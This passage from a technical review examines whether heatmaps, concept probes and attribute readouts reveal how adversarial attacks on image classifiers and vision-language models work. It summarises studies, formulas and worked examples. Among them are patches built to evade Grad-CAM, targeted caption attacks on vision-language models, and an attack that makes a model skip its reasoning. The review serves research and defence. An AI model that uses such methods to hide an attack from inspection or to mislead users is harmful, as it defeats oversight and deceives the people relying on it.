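is above 1 if the square promotes the target more than twice as much as it suppresses the true class, and below −1 in the reverse case. Xu and colleagues call everything in between balanced. For example, if restoring a square costs the target 0.8 points and gives the true class 0.2, then r = log₂ 4 = 2, so the square mainly promotes.

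In their definitions, Xu and colleagues replace zero and negative values with a small positive number, so a square that neither promotes nor suppresses counts as balanced. Their pictures leave out the least influential squares, which limits this problem. Xu and colleagues also restore each square while the others stay changed, so the effects of the squares need not add up to the effect of the whole attack.

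In the attack from "badger" to "computer", most squares mainly promoted the target, although the class activation maps also show suppression. When Xu and colleagues attacked a photograph of a Japanese spaniel using different target classes, the squares that promoted the target differed from one target to the next.

The attack was much harder when confined to the region that mattered most for the true class. In an attack from "flatworm" to "knot", the largest change in any square rose from 0.25 to 1.2. Xu and colleagues say this is because the attack needs to promote the target class, whose region lies elsewhere in the image.

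They also measured, over 5,000 attacked images, how much of the attacker's change falls in the regions that heatmaps mark. They kept the top 30% of each map as a mask B and computed

overlap = ‖B · d‖ / ‖d‖,

where B · d is the part of the change inside the mask. They did this for four attacks and three kinds of heatmap, using the true-class map of the clean image and the target-class map of the attacked one. An attack designed to concentrate on small groups of pixels scored highest, and an attack that changes every pixel scored lowest. The choice of heatmap made little difference.

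This score measures where the attacker's change lies, not whether the map moved. It also needs a baseline, because a change spread evenly over the image would score about 0.55, the square root of 0.3, wherever the map was.

### How both results can be right

Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, drew maps for both the true class and the wrong class, on clean and attacked images. They used a convolutional network and CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. Under projected gradient descent, the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class stayed in the same region, much as Gu and Tresp had found, so someone who sees only that map will notice little. But the map for the true class changed strongly, and the map for the wrong class moved close to where the true-class map had been. They compared the maps by eye, so it is hard to say how consistent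 this pattern is.

Rescaling can hide the change even more completely. Take an invented class activation map with three positions, on a dog's head, on its body and in the background:

| Input | Explained class | Head | Body | Background | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Spaniel | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Clean | Bullfrog | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Attacked | Spaniel | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Attacked | Bullfrog | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 |

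The attack lowers the "spaniel" score by 3 points and raises the "bullfrog" score by 10.5. But if each map is divided by its own largest value, all four maps become (1, 0.5, 0), and Gu and Tresp's subtraction gives a blank map. The change is obvious when the maps share a common scale, which Xu and colleagues used.

*Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* proves a minimum for this change. If the values in a map add up to the score of its class, the map must change in total by at least as much as the score does. A successful attack has to close the whole gap between the scores of the true class and the target. Averaged over the two maps, the total change is therefore at least

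½ · (S(x, y) − S(x, t)).

In the spaniel example, the minimum is 3.75 and the actual average is 6.75. The theorem applies to the original values, so the bright area need not move, and the result doesn't apply to maps that have been rescaled separately. The theorem also doesn't specify which of the two maps changes. In one of the paper's examples, an attack that also tried to preserve the true-class map altered the target-class map even more than an ordinary attack did.

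Even when a heatmap moves to follow the attacker's class, it shows only a location. Xu and colleagues report that in their attack from "Japanese spaniel" to "bullfrog", the suppressing squares lay on the spaniel's face and the promoting squares lay "at the face of bullfrog". The photograph contains no bullfrog, so the phrase can only refer to the part of the dog's photograph that the "bullfrog" map marked. The map can't show whether the "bullfrog" score came from something in the photograph that resembles a bullfrog or from a pattern the attacker added.

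### Visible patches

A visible adversarial patch provides a known cause to check a heatmap against. The attacker replaces a small area of the image, changing its pixels by any amount, and leaves the rest alone, so the change in the output must come from the patch.

Subramanya and colleagues put an adversarial patch covering 8.2% of the image in the corner of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The patch made the network output a randomly chosen target class almost every time. On average, 76% of the Grad-CAM map for the target class fell inside the patch. In two other networks, the figures were 62% and 71%. A user who sees a map concentrated on the patch in this way has good reason to be suspicious.

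The map doesn't always highlight the patch. Subramanya and colleagues also made one patch for each target class in a smaller collection, and each patch worked on many images. The patch for "bus" succeeded on 93% of images, but practically none of the map fell on it. For "plant" the figures were 99% and 1%. They had not tried to hide these patches. When they did design patches to avoid showing up in Grad-CAM, the share of the map inside the patch fell from 76% to 7% in the first experiment, although the attack then reached its target only 78% of the time.

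Patches designed not to show up in Grad-CAM heatmaps also showed up less in maps from a second method, which covers parts of the image and records how far the score drops. In a test on another network, 32% of the second method's map fell on these patches, compared with 80% on ordinary patches.

In *LaVAN* (2018), Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg found that gradients often fail to single out the patch. Their patches covered about 2% of the image and did not touch the main object. They were testing a suggestion by Tom Brown and colleagues (2017) that a patch works because it is much more salient to the network than real objects are. They adjusted the whole image in small steps until the network returned to the original class, then mapped the accumulated adjustments. For a whale that the network had classified as a baseball, the map marked both the patch and the whale's body. In two other examples,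 the map left the patch mostly unmarked.

These results are compatible with the Grad-CAM ones because Grad-CAM estimates what contributes to the target's score, whereas these maps show which adjustments would restore the true class. Making the whale more whale-like is one such adjustment, and it requires no change to the patch.

### Vision transformers and vision-language models

A vision transformer cuts the image into square pieces and uses attention weights to decide how much information each piece takes from the others. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) replaced one piece, about 0.5% of the image, with an untargeted adversarial patch. In a convolutional network, the patch received 0.55% of the gradient map for the wrong class, roughly in proportion to its area. In a transformer of similar size, it received 2.21%, four times as much,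 although almost 98% of the map still lay elsewhere. The shares were similar in the maps for the true class (0.42% and 1.98%), so the patch stands out in the transformer for either class.

Gu and colleagues saw the same effect in attention rollout, a map made by multiplying the attention weights of successive layers. But as *Protego* (2025) points out, rollout doesn't depend on the class being explained, so it can't show which class the patch supports. In *What Helps—and What Hurts*, Su and Luo (2026) found that three attack methods that leave no visible patch raised the ratio of supporting to opposing evidence in a transformer's heatmaps. They use this ratio to detect attacks.

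CLIP, a vision-language model, classifies an image by measuring how well it matches each class name. In *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024) mapped how well each part of an image matched the name of the true class. After an untargeted attack, the map moved to other objects or the background, or disappeared. For one picture, they attribute the misclassification to the map's shift onto the wrong object. They drew maps only for the true class, so the maps don't show which parts of the image supported the wrong class. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) also reports that maps on attacked images are often scattered or focused on irrelevant regions. Both papers use these maps to motivate a new training method, but neither measures how often the maps shift.

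*Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) gives an example of an attack meant to make a model describe a brown house as red. On the attacked image, a modern heatmap for "red" highlighted the house, and the model's similarity score for "red" had doubled from 0.18 to 0.36. The map correctly showed which object the word referred to, but it did not show that the house was brown.

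Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, made a larger measurement on a recent model, Qwen3-VL-8B. They attacked only the tenth of each image that received the most attention while the model described it. Over 1,000 pairs of images and target texts, the average attention on that area fell by half, and its share of all attention to the image fell from roughly 39% to 20%. The area still received more attention on average than the rest of the image. Attention therefore moved away from the attacker's change, whereas in the 2021 experiment it moved toward the patch. The attack may have changed the words the model writes, which could explain part of the shift because the measurement averages over those words.

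### Hidden units labelled with concepts

Xu and colleagues also used a method called network dissection to look for what the network detects in an attacked image. The method starts from images in which people have outlined concepts such as colours, materials and objects. It labels a hidden unit (one channel of a layer) with the concept whose outlines best match the areas where the unit is most active. It measures the match by dividing the area the two share by the area they cover together.

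Researchers attacked images without a target class and ranked a network's units by how much their active areas changed. In most comparisons, the most sensitive units matched concepts significantly better than randomly chosen units, and the connection was stronger in deep layers. This suggests that attacks disturb units with recognizable meanings. It doesn't show that the units move toward any particular class, because the attacks had no target.

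In two targeted examples, activity in the network shifted from the original class toward the attacker's class. When an attack changed "table lamp" to "studio couch", units for lamps in a deep layer became less active and units for sofas became more active. When another changed "airliner" to "seashore", units for airplanes became less active and units for beaches became more active. Xu and colleagues don't report how many images behave this way.

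Colour units in an early layer responded less consistently. A unit for "orange" responded less to the attacked lamp, which Xu and colleagues relate to the colour of lamplight. A unit for "blue" stayed active in the airliner photograph, and they point out that blue fits both the sky around an airliner and the sea.

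## How concept readouts move toward the target class

In one photograph, the network's sofa units became more active when an attack changed the output from "table lamp" to "studio couch". In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes*, Gulshad, Metzen and colleagues (2019) looked for the same kind of movement in three image collections. Instead of single units, they used attributes, which a small model predicts from the network's activations. For a clean photograph of a painted bunting, the small model predicted "red belly" and "blue head". After an attack changed the network's output to "herring gull", the small model predicted "white belly" and "white head", which the bird doesn't have.

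### Attributes of birds, animals and objects

The collections come with hand-made lists that give a value to every attribute for every class. Gulshad and colleagues used one list for all painted buntings, whatever a particular photograph shows. They fine-tuned a large convolutional network (ResNet-152) as an ordinary classifier and then trained the attribute predictor on its features. If θ(x) is the row of features for image x, the predictor is a single matrix W:

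g(x) = θ(x) · W.

The output g(x) has one number per attribute. Training adjusts W so that g(x) matches the true class's attribute list better than any other class's list. The predictor can also classify images by assigning each one to the class whose attribute list is nearest to g(x).

The table gives the size of each collection and the accuracy of both classifiers. The last column shows the ordinary classifier's accuracy under an attack with ε = 0.01, the smallest budget tried.

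| Collection | Images | Classes | Attributes | Ordinary, clean | Attribute-based, clean | Ordinary, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 11,788 | 200 | 312 | 81.0% | 76.9% | 31% |
| Animals | 37,322 | 50 | 85 | 93.5% | 93.8% | 70.5% |
| Objects | 78,017 | 230 | 359 | 80.0% | 82.8% | 50% |

The figures for attacked images of birds and animals come from a second paper, *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes* (Gulshad, Akata and colleagues, 2019). The figure for objects comes from *Explaining with Counter Visual Attributes and Examples* (Gulshad, 2020). The attack, as written in both papers, is untargeted.

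All of these experiments attack the ordinary classifier, not the attribute predictor, but the attack can still change the predicted attributes because both use the same features. On birds, however, the attack lowered the attribute-based classifier's accuracy by only about 20 percentage points, to roughly 57%, while the ordinary classifier's fell by 50 points, to 31%. So for at least a quarter of the photographs, the predicted attributes were still closest to those of the true species even though the ordinary classifier got the species wrong.

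Gulshad and colleagues suggest that bird species share many attributes, so an attack has to change many of them to change the predicted species. This is hard to follow, since species that share most of their attributes differ in fewer. Perhaps features that barely cross one classifier's boundary often don't cross another's, but that doesn't explain why the two classifiers lost about equally on animals.

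Only the first paper reports targeted attacks, for which Gulshad and colleagues chose a random wrong class for each image. Accuracy fell less than under untargeted attacks in all three collections, which they attribute to the choice of targets, many of which look nothing like the true class. The attribute-based classifier again did much better than the ordinary one on birds, and slightly worse on animals and objects. Like the success rates of Kurakin and colleagues, these figures don't measure how often an attack reached its target.

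### How far the attributes move

To measure the movement, Gulshad and colleagues compared two distances. If φ(c) is the list for class c, y the true class and k the wrong class after the attack, the distances are

‖g(x + d) − g(x)‖ and ‖φ(k) − φ(y)‖.

The first distance is how far the attack moved the predicted attributes, and the second is how far apart the two classes' attribute lists are. The comparison used only the 20% of attributes that changed most. The first distance was smaller than the second for animals and objects, but the two overlapped for birds. The second paper concludes from the animal results that attributes change toward the wrong class "but not completely".

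An attack can change the predicted class by moving the attributes only part of the way toward the target class. Suppose the attributes are "red belly" and "white belly", with values of (1, 0) for buntings and (0, 1) for gulls, and the attribute-based classifier picks the class with the nearest values. An attack changes a bunting's predicted attributes from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.5), a move of 0.64, which is less than half the distance of 1.41 between the two classes. The classifier now outputs "gull", because the attributes are 0.64 from the gull values and 0.78 from the bunting values. The boundary lies halfway between the two classes' values, so "red belly" can still be at 0.4 when the class changes.

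The first distance measures only how far the attributes moved, not in which direction. A move from (0.9, 0.1) to (1.3, 0.6) is just as long but leaves the bunting much closer to its own list. The overlap for birds is also ambiguous. Gulshad and colleagues read it as a sign that bird attributes change more than others, but the lists of similar species are close together, so the distances could overlap even if the attributes moved no further than they did for animals.

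A second comparison measured direction and found that, for most attacked images, the predicted attributes were closer to the wrong class's list than to the true class's. Gulshad and colleagues don't say whether they selected images that the ordinary classifier got wrong or images that the attribute-based classifier got wrong. If they used the ordinary classifier's errors, the result would be strong evidence that the attributes move toward the wrong class. If they used the attribute-based classifier's errors, the result is almost true by definition, because that classifier outputs the class with the nearest list. They also don't report the distances separately for targeted attacks.

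### Looking for the attributes in the image

Gulshad and colleagues also checked whether predicted attributes could be located in the image, a step called grounding. A separate object detector, trained on other photographs, draws boxes around things it recognizes and labels each box with an object and an attribute. A predicted attribute counts as located if it matches one of these labels.

On clean images, the detector located the most distinctive attributes correctly. On attacked images, it found attributes that the two classes share but usually not those that belong only to the wrong class. In one of the three targeted examples from the bird collection, it found none of the target's attributes. In another it found "black tail", which both species have, but not "solid back". In the third it failed to find "striped wing", the target's most distinctive attribute. The result was similar for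 a strawberry that the network called a mango after an untargeted attack, where the detector drew no box for "has nutlets" or "is big". Gulshad adds that the detector sometimes draws a box for a wrong-class attribute in the wrong place, as it did for a "black tail" that the bird didn't have.

The way they chose the attributes makes this result likely. For an attacked image, they ranked each attribute i by

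gᵢ(x + d) − φᵢ(y),

which is how much its predicted value exceeds the value on the true class's list. This favours attributes that the true class lacks, and a detector that works properly shouldn't find those in the photograph. A missing box may also just mean that the detector, which learned 400 attributes, has no label for something like "multicolored breast". Grounding on these images still shows that the predictor can report attributes without visible support. But the evidence consists of printed examples, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

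### After adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly attacks the network during training and teaches it to classify the attacked images correctly. With ε = 0.01, this raised the ordinary classifier's accuracy on attacked images from 70.5% to 92.2% for animals and from 50% to 78% for objects. The attribute-based classifier's accuracy rose by about 18 points on animals and 22 on objects, but only 7 on birds.

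With adversarial training, the predicted attributes also returned to those of the true class. Gulshad and colleagues compared the attributes predicted by the standard and adversarially trained networks on attacked images that only the latter classified correctly. The distances between them looked similar to those between attacked and clean images. In one example, "blue head", a distinctive attribute of the true species, was missing from the standard network's top attributes. It reappeared after adversarial training, and the detector could locate it.

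For the images where attacks still succeeded against the adversarially trained network, the first paper again found attributes closer to the wrong class. So in both networks the attributes tended to agree with the class the network output, right or wrong. The adversarially trained network had its own predictor, trained on its features, so the comparison between the two networks doesn't use a fixed readout.

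### Attributes built from class lists

This agreement may say little about the network, because the predictor learned only from lists for whole classes. Each training step takes an image x of class y and a wrong class k whose list matches it too well, and updates the matrix by

W ← W + η · θ(x)ᵀ · (φ(y) − φ(k)),

where η is the step size. (The loss printed in the papers has the two classes the wrong way round, but this update has the right sign.) Every step adds a multiple of the difference between two lists. If W starts at zero, the predicted attributes of any image are therefore a weighted sum of the class lists:

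g(x) = Σ q(c) · φ(c).

The weight q(c) depends on how similar the image's features are to those of the training images, and the weights add up to zero. The 85 attributes predicted for an animal are therefore calculated from at most 49 independent numbers, which describe how strongly the features indicate each class. An attribute with the same value for every class would always get a readout of zero, however clearly it showed in the photograph.

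With such a predictor, an attack that moves weight from "bunting" to "gull" must raise "white belly" and lower "red belly". Attributes on which the two lists agree won't change. This can happen even if nothing inside the network corresponds to a white belly. The experiments therefore can't show whether the network registers a white belly and so outputs "gull", or registers "gull" directly.

The attributes still have some meaning. A white belly in a photograph may well increase the weight of every white-bellied species. The weights also differ from the ordinary classifier's scores, which is how the attributes of many attacked birds could still match the true species.

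Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured how much difference class-level lists make, using newer models and the same bird photographs without attacks. The collection's annotations of individual photographs agree with the class-level labels for only about 82% of image-concept pairs, and for 84% when the annotator was most certain. The two standard models in the study still matched about 95% of the class-level labels, so they must have predicted some attributes from the species.

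They also trained a model that computes each concept score from a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so that they could trace the score to a place on the bird. With class-level labels, the patch was near the right part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model mostly used the head to predict attributes of the body, wings and tail. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% and 46%.

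A concept embedding model is related to the concept bottleneck model and represents each concept by a vector. In one such model, blurring the body part named in a concept lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. If the predictor of Gulshad and colleagues behaves similarly, an attack could change "red belly" to "white belly" by altering only the network's representation of the head.

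### Probes in early and late layers of CLIP

Labels for individual images reduce this problem. In a small experiment with fruit and vegetables, two people labelled each photograph with the colours, shapes and backgrounds they saw. The dataset had 36 classes, with 2,579 photographs for training and 336 for testing. The researchers kept CLIP's image encoder unchanged, added a classifier to it, and trained a linear probe for each concept at each layer from 0 to 11.

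They then attacked a photograph of a lemon until the classifier classified it as "tomato", which took only a few steps. In layer 11, the readout for "oval" faded and the one for "sphere" appeared. In layers 0 and 6, the readout for "sphere" didn't change. When they attacked a tomato toward "lemon" instead, "sphere" disappeared from layer 11. An attack from "lemon" to "banana" left "yellow", which both fruits share, unchanged in all three layers.

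The researchers suggest using this pattern to detect attacks by looking for concepts that are absent in early layers and present in late ones, or that appear and then vanish. In one attacked image, one concept's readout rose from 0.35 in layer 4 to 0.8 in layer 8, then fell to 0 in layer 10. They describe this detection idea as an early-stage claim.

The results for "sphere" may have a simpler explanation. Even on clean images, the "sphere" probe works better in late layers, so an early probe might miss a change in shape. Colour probes work about equally well in all layers, so the most useful test would be whether "red" rises in the early layers when an attack makes the model classify a lemon as a tomato. The researchers don't report this. The result for "yellow" is also weak evidence, because the readout should stay high whether the probe still detects the lemon's colour or detects a banana.

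The researchers aren't confident that the probes measure the intended concepts. They suspect that the late appearance of "sphere" could be a labelling artifact, and they note that some concepts nearly coincide with classes. For example, "pulp" is almost the same as "orange or lemon", so a probe for "pulp" could learn the fruit instead.

### Bird-like shapes

*HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) also maps where a category, such as "bird" or "mammal", seems to be present in an image. It trains a linear classifier for the category on the activations at single positions of a hidden layer. The positive examples are positions that a gradient-based map marks as important for the category, and the negative examples come from other categories and from backgrounds. *HINT* then applies the classifier to every position of a new image to produce the map.

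Wang and colleagues attacked images of various things until the network output "bird", then mapped the network's response for "bird" across the attacked images. On a coffee mug, the map marked the only pointed shape among mostly round ones. They conclude that some attacks make the network respond to details that already resemble the target class as if they were parts of it.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 300 attacked images. Most of the regions marked as "bird" appeared, by eye, to contain pointed shapes. They trained a new classifier on the activations in these regions and used it to locate birds in real photographs. It succeeded on 64.3% of them, compared with 70.1% for the classifier trained on real birds. So the attack produced activations similar enough to those of real birds to train a classifier to locate birds.

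That similarity arises partly because the regions were selected with the original "bird" classifier, so the new classifier was trained on activations that the original already classified as "bird". The test also needs a comparison with the clean images. Wang and colleagues found that their "bird" classifier responds to the wheels of unattacked cars, because some units are active for both categories. A clean coffee mug might therefore produce a weak "bird" response at the same pointed shape, in which case the attack would have strengthened an existing response.

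In one of their examples, an attack changed the output for a photograph of a lion to "bird", but the map for "mammal", a correct category, still covered most of the lion's face, much as it did on the clean photograph. Gulshad and colleagues' attribute predictor could hardly show this, because it describes the whole image with one set of values. But the lion example is only one image, and "mammal" is a broad category that might survive an attack more easily than "lion".

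### What models write about attacked images

Vision-language models can describe an image in words, so researchers can check whether an attack also changes the description. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) paired 1,000 photographs with random target photographs. They altered each source photograph so that the model's image encoder gave it nearly the same representation as the target. They then had the model describe the altered photograph in one sentence and used a separate language model to check whether the description fitted the target.

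When each pixel could change by up to 5% of the brightness range, 41% of Granite-Vision's descriptions fitted the target, compared with 26% for FastVLM, 9% for Qwen2.5-VL and 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision. In one success, Granite-Vision described a military tank as an ambulance. Larger changes raised Granite-Vision's figure to 47% and Qwen2.5-VL's to 25%. In a separate untargeted attack, at least 93% of descriptions no longer fitted the original photograph, even with the smallest pixel changes tested. Making a model abandon the true content is thus much easier than making it describe the attacker's target. Zini and colleagues don't report how many of the failed targeted attacks still produced a correct description of the original photograph.

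An attack can also change one detail and leave the rest of the description accurate. In an example from *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*, the attacker wanted GPT-4 to identify an animal watching a device on a desk as a dog. The attack changed that answer, but GPT-4 still correctly described the device as an older laptop with a thick case.

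Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupted but Correct*, compared written descriptions with readouts of internal activations in a larger version of Qwen2.5-VL. They attacked 200 photographs with the target caption "A coconut." They read the activations at an intermediate stage by applying the model's output layer, which ranks all 152,064 items in its vocabulary. By the researchers' criterion, the attack on the image encoder succeeded for 47 images and failed for the other 153. The description mentioned a coconut for 38 of those 47 images but not for the other nine.

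At the point where image information enters the language model, "coconut" rose in the ranking in all three groups, by an average of 5,724 places in the first, 2,274 in the second and 3,619 in the third. By the last layer, it was still 3,754 places above its clean-image rank in the first group, but 1,580 places below it in the third. Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the language model determines whether the attack affects the text, by amplifying the change for some images and suppressing it for others. If so, an internal readout can move toward the target class while the description still matches the image's true content.

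The movement was modest, however. Even after the attack, "coconut" ranked around 9,000th on average where the image enters the language model. Another measurement also looks wrong. They report that "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th after the word "A" for all 200 photographs, clean and attacked, and treat this as a fixed property of the model. But a model that can caption photographs has to predict different words after "A" for different photographs, so the constant rank suggests that the image never entered the calculation. The results for the layers come from a separate measurement, but they need repeating on other models and with other target words.

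The reasoning that a model writes before its answer is the text most like an explanation. In *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) asked three older models multiple-choice questions about images and told them to reason first. One attack aimed only to change the answer to any wrong letter. When it succeeded, the reasoning also changed in 100% of cases for MiniGPT4, 98% for LLaVA and 84% for OpenFlamingo.

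The new reasoning often supported the wrong answer by reinterpreting something visible. In one case a model took a panda's black eye patches for sunglasses on a monkey. In another it described a panda as a "black and white photograph of a bison" with a shaggy coat. The image does contain black and white, but no shaggy coat. These examples were selected, and the percentages count any change in the reasoning, even a trivial one, so neither shows how often the text described the wrong object.

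Reasoning also made the models harder to attack. Under this attack, LLaVA answered 36% of one set of questions correctly when it reasoned first, and less than 1% when it answered directly. Wang and colleagues therefore designed an attack that makes the model skip the reasoning, which reduced LLaVA's accuracy to 12%. When this attack works as intended, the user gets a wrong answer with no explanation to check.

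## Why the attack's features mix with true-class evidence inside the network

Suppose an attack changes a network's prediction from "lemon" to "tomato" and the "sphere" readout rises. The attack may have activated the same internal feature that a real sphere does. It may also have activated many unrelated features that together raise the readout, and part of the readout may come from the lemon's own shape. Comparing a layer's activations before and after the attack can help show what the attack added.

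### The attack as a change in activations

Mikriukov and colleagues made this comparison on a large scale. They took 50 photographs from each of eight ImageNet classes (four kinds of road vehicle, horses, zebras, oranges and bananas) and attacked each photograph toward the seven other classes. With three attack methods and five convolutional networks, this produced 42,000 attacked images. Each attack changes a layer's activations a(x) by

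D = a(x + d) − a(x).

The change an attack makes to the network's activations grows from layer to layer. Mikriukov and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between clean and attacked activations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the deepest layers they compared in ResNet50 and MobileNet, the similarity fell to nearly 0.2 under the two attacks with the largest effect.

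Mikriukov and colleagues then used principal component analysis to count the directions that account for most of D. In the ResNet50 layer they analysed, which has 2,048 channels, about 55 components captured half of the variation in D under projected gradient descent, and about 485 captured 90%. In ResNet18, with 512 channels, the figures were about 59 and 300. They conclude that attacks use "few meaningful directions", but needing 300 of ResNet18's 512 components to capture 90% of the variation isn't few. They also don't give the same figures for clean activations, which may be just as concentrated. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) likewise reports that a small set of directions captures much of what attacks do, and uses this to speed up attacks on networks whose internals the attacker can't see.

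The more interesting test was whether a single direction could replace the attack. Mikriukov and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization to find three components for each attack. For a component m of length 1, they added only the part of D that lies along m, in growing amounts:

a(x) + γ · (D · m) m.

The remaining layers computed the class probabilities from these altered activations. At γ = 0 the activations match the clean image's, and at γ = 1 they include as much of m as the attack supplied. One or two of the three components typically raised the target's probability and lowered the true class's, as the attack does. These probabilities changed more slowly with γ than they did for the whole of D, so a component may need a γ above 1, which makes it larger than it was in the actual attack.

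The third component usually supported the true class, which Mikriukov and colleagues suggest may be a side effect of their method. Non-negative factorization can't handle negative numbers, so they first set every negative entry of D to zero. If an attack raises one channel by 3 and lowers another by 3, only the rise remains. The components therefore describe only the increases the attack caused, and much of the lost true-class evidence could lie in the decreases they discarded.

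### The same directions from different starting classes

Mikriukov and colleagues also compared components across attacks. For attacks on ResNet50 with the target "taxi", they compared 63 directions, three from each combination of seven starting classes and three attack methods. These included two large groups of about 20 similar directions each, and both groups contained directions from attacks that began from vehicles, animals and fruit. Since there were 21 combinations, each group could contain one component from almost every one. The conference version of the study, *Unveiling the Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024), describes the components as a "global set" and as specific to the target class.

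The groups are good evidence that the components depend little on the starting class, but weaker evidence that they are specific to the target. Each comparison holds the target fixed, so it doesn't show how much "taxi" components differ from "banana" components. Two directions without negative entries also can't have a negative cosine similarity, so even unrelated components will look somewhat alike. With only eight classes, half of them road vehicles, it's hard to know how general the pattern is.

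Mikriukov and colleagues compared attacks only with one another, so their results don't show whether the "taxi" components resemble the activations of real taxis. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared attacked images with real ones, using all the activations of the last convolutional layer. Many attacked images were unusually far from real images of their true class, and the great majority had moved toward real images of the target class.

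### Changed, reranked and new concepts

In a separate experiment, Mikriukov and colleagues looked for concepts in the activations instead of in D. They factorized the activations of clean and attacked images separately, then matched each concept from one set with the most similar concept from the other. When they attacked fire trucks toward "taxi" in ResNet18, the concept "windshield" marked different areas of the image. Under one attack, the importance of "cabin bottom" changed from −7.61 to −24.97, and the concept dropped from the top of the ranking. The same attack produced a new, uninterpretable concept.

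Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest change that succeeds, altered the fewest concepts in all five networks. In the fire truck example, every concept still had a counterpart afterward, but the concept rankings before and after the attack had a correlation of only 0.6.

Factorizing the attacked images separately again refits the concept vectors, which can change the concepts even without an attack. Two sets of clean fire truck images would also yield somewhat different concepts, and comparing them would show how many "new" concepts to expect without an attack. Refitting probably doesn't explain the whole result, since stronger attacks changed more concepts. But an uninterpretable concept could be either a feature that the attack produced or a mixture of features that the factorization happened to combine.

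### Features that share directions

Networks themselves also seem to combine features. In this research, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents as a direction in its activations. A layer with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks use these extra directions when each feature is rarely active, which is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, which means that activating one feature also changes the readouts of others.

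Write zᵢ for the strength of feature i and vᵢ for its direction, with every direction of length 1. The activations are the sum of all zᵢ vᵢ, and the linear readout of feature j is

vⱼ · a = zⱼ + Σ zᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ),

where the sum runs over all features other than j. The readout equals the feature's own strength plus its overlap with every other active feature. On ordinary images most features are inactive, so the sum usually stays small.

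An attacker can make the interference between overlapping features large by changing many of them slightly. Suppose 200 features each overlap with "sphere" by 0.05, and an attack raises each of them by 0.1. Each feature adds only 0.005 to the "sphere" readout, but together they add 1, even though the sphere feature itself hasn't changed.

To see where the image and the attack come in, split each strength into tᵢ, its value on the clean image, and sᵢ, the amount the attack adds or removes. The readout on the attacked image is then

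vⱼ · a(x + d) = tⱼ + sⱼ + Σ tᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ) + Σ sᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ).

Two of these four parts come from the clean image and two from the attack. A concept method gives only their total. In a deep network the split is partly a convention, because the effect of the attacker's change depends on the image it is applied to.

### The best direction for an attack

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) worked out which change an attacker should make when features overlap, in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They invented a task in which each class has its own group of inputs and the true class is the one whose inputs have the largest sum, so the true class can always be computed. A linear network compresses the inputs x into a = Wx, which has fewer dimensions than there are classes, and computes the score of class c as w(c) · a.

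A change d to the input changes the activations by Wd. The target's lead over the true class y therefore grows by

(w(t) − w(y)) · Wd = d · Wᵀ(w(t) − w(y)).

The vector on the right of the last dot is fixed. For a given length of d, the dot product is largest when d points the same way as that vector, so the best attack is

d ∝ Wᵀ(w(t) − w(y)).

Let v be the direction in which an input enters the activations, and let w(t) and w(y) be the class directions of the target and the true class. The attacker should change that input in proportion to v · (w(t) − w(y)). When all class directions are at right angles, only the inputs of the true class and the target need to change. When they overlap, the attacker should also change the inputs of unrelated classes, raising those that overlap more with the target than with the true class and lowering those that overlap less. An explanation of such an attack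 could therefore include features unrelated to either class.

Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with the attacks that projected gradient descent finds. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored 0. The close match mostly confirms the algebra, because projected gradient descent follows the gradient, and in a linear network the gradient of the target's lead is the formula itself, whether or not the directions overlap.

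The control experiments give more evidence about overlap. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks changed the network's output without also changing the true class. In networks with two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight.

Overlap can also explain why an attack computed on one network often works on another. Rotating all the directions together leaves the overlaps unchanged, so two networks whose directions differ only by a rotation have the same best attack. Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the inputs were correlated during training, which determines how freely a network can arrange its directions. With uncorrelated inputs, 5% of attacks transferred to a network trained from a different random start. When inputs were active in pairs, 33% transferred, and when correlations linked all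 the classes in a ring, 98% did. Checking a concept readout against a second network may therefore fail to expose an attack, because the same attack could mislead both readouts if the networks learned the same overlaps from similar data.

### How much overlap matters in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then studied image classifiers, mainly vision transformers, to which they added a narrow layer just before the class scores. They examined how each attack affected classes other than the true class and the target. For example, an attack from "truck" to "car" also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score. If overlap is responsible, the effect on class c should be proportional to w(c) · (w(t) − w(y)). They measured the correlation between this prediction and the attack's effect on each class score.

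The table shows their results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Average overlap is the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of class directions.

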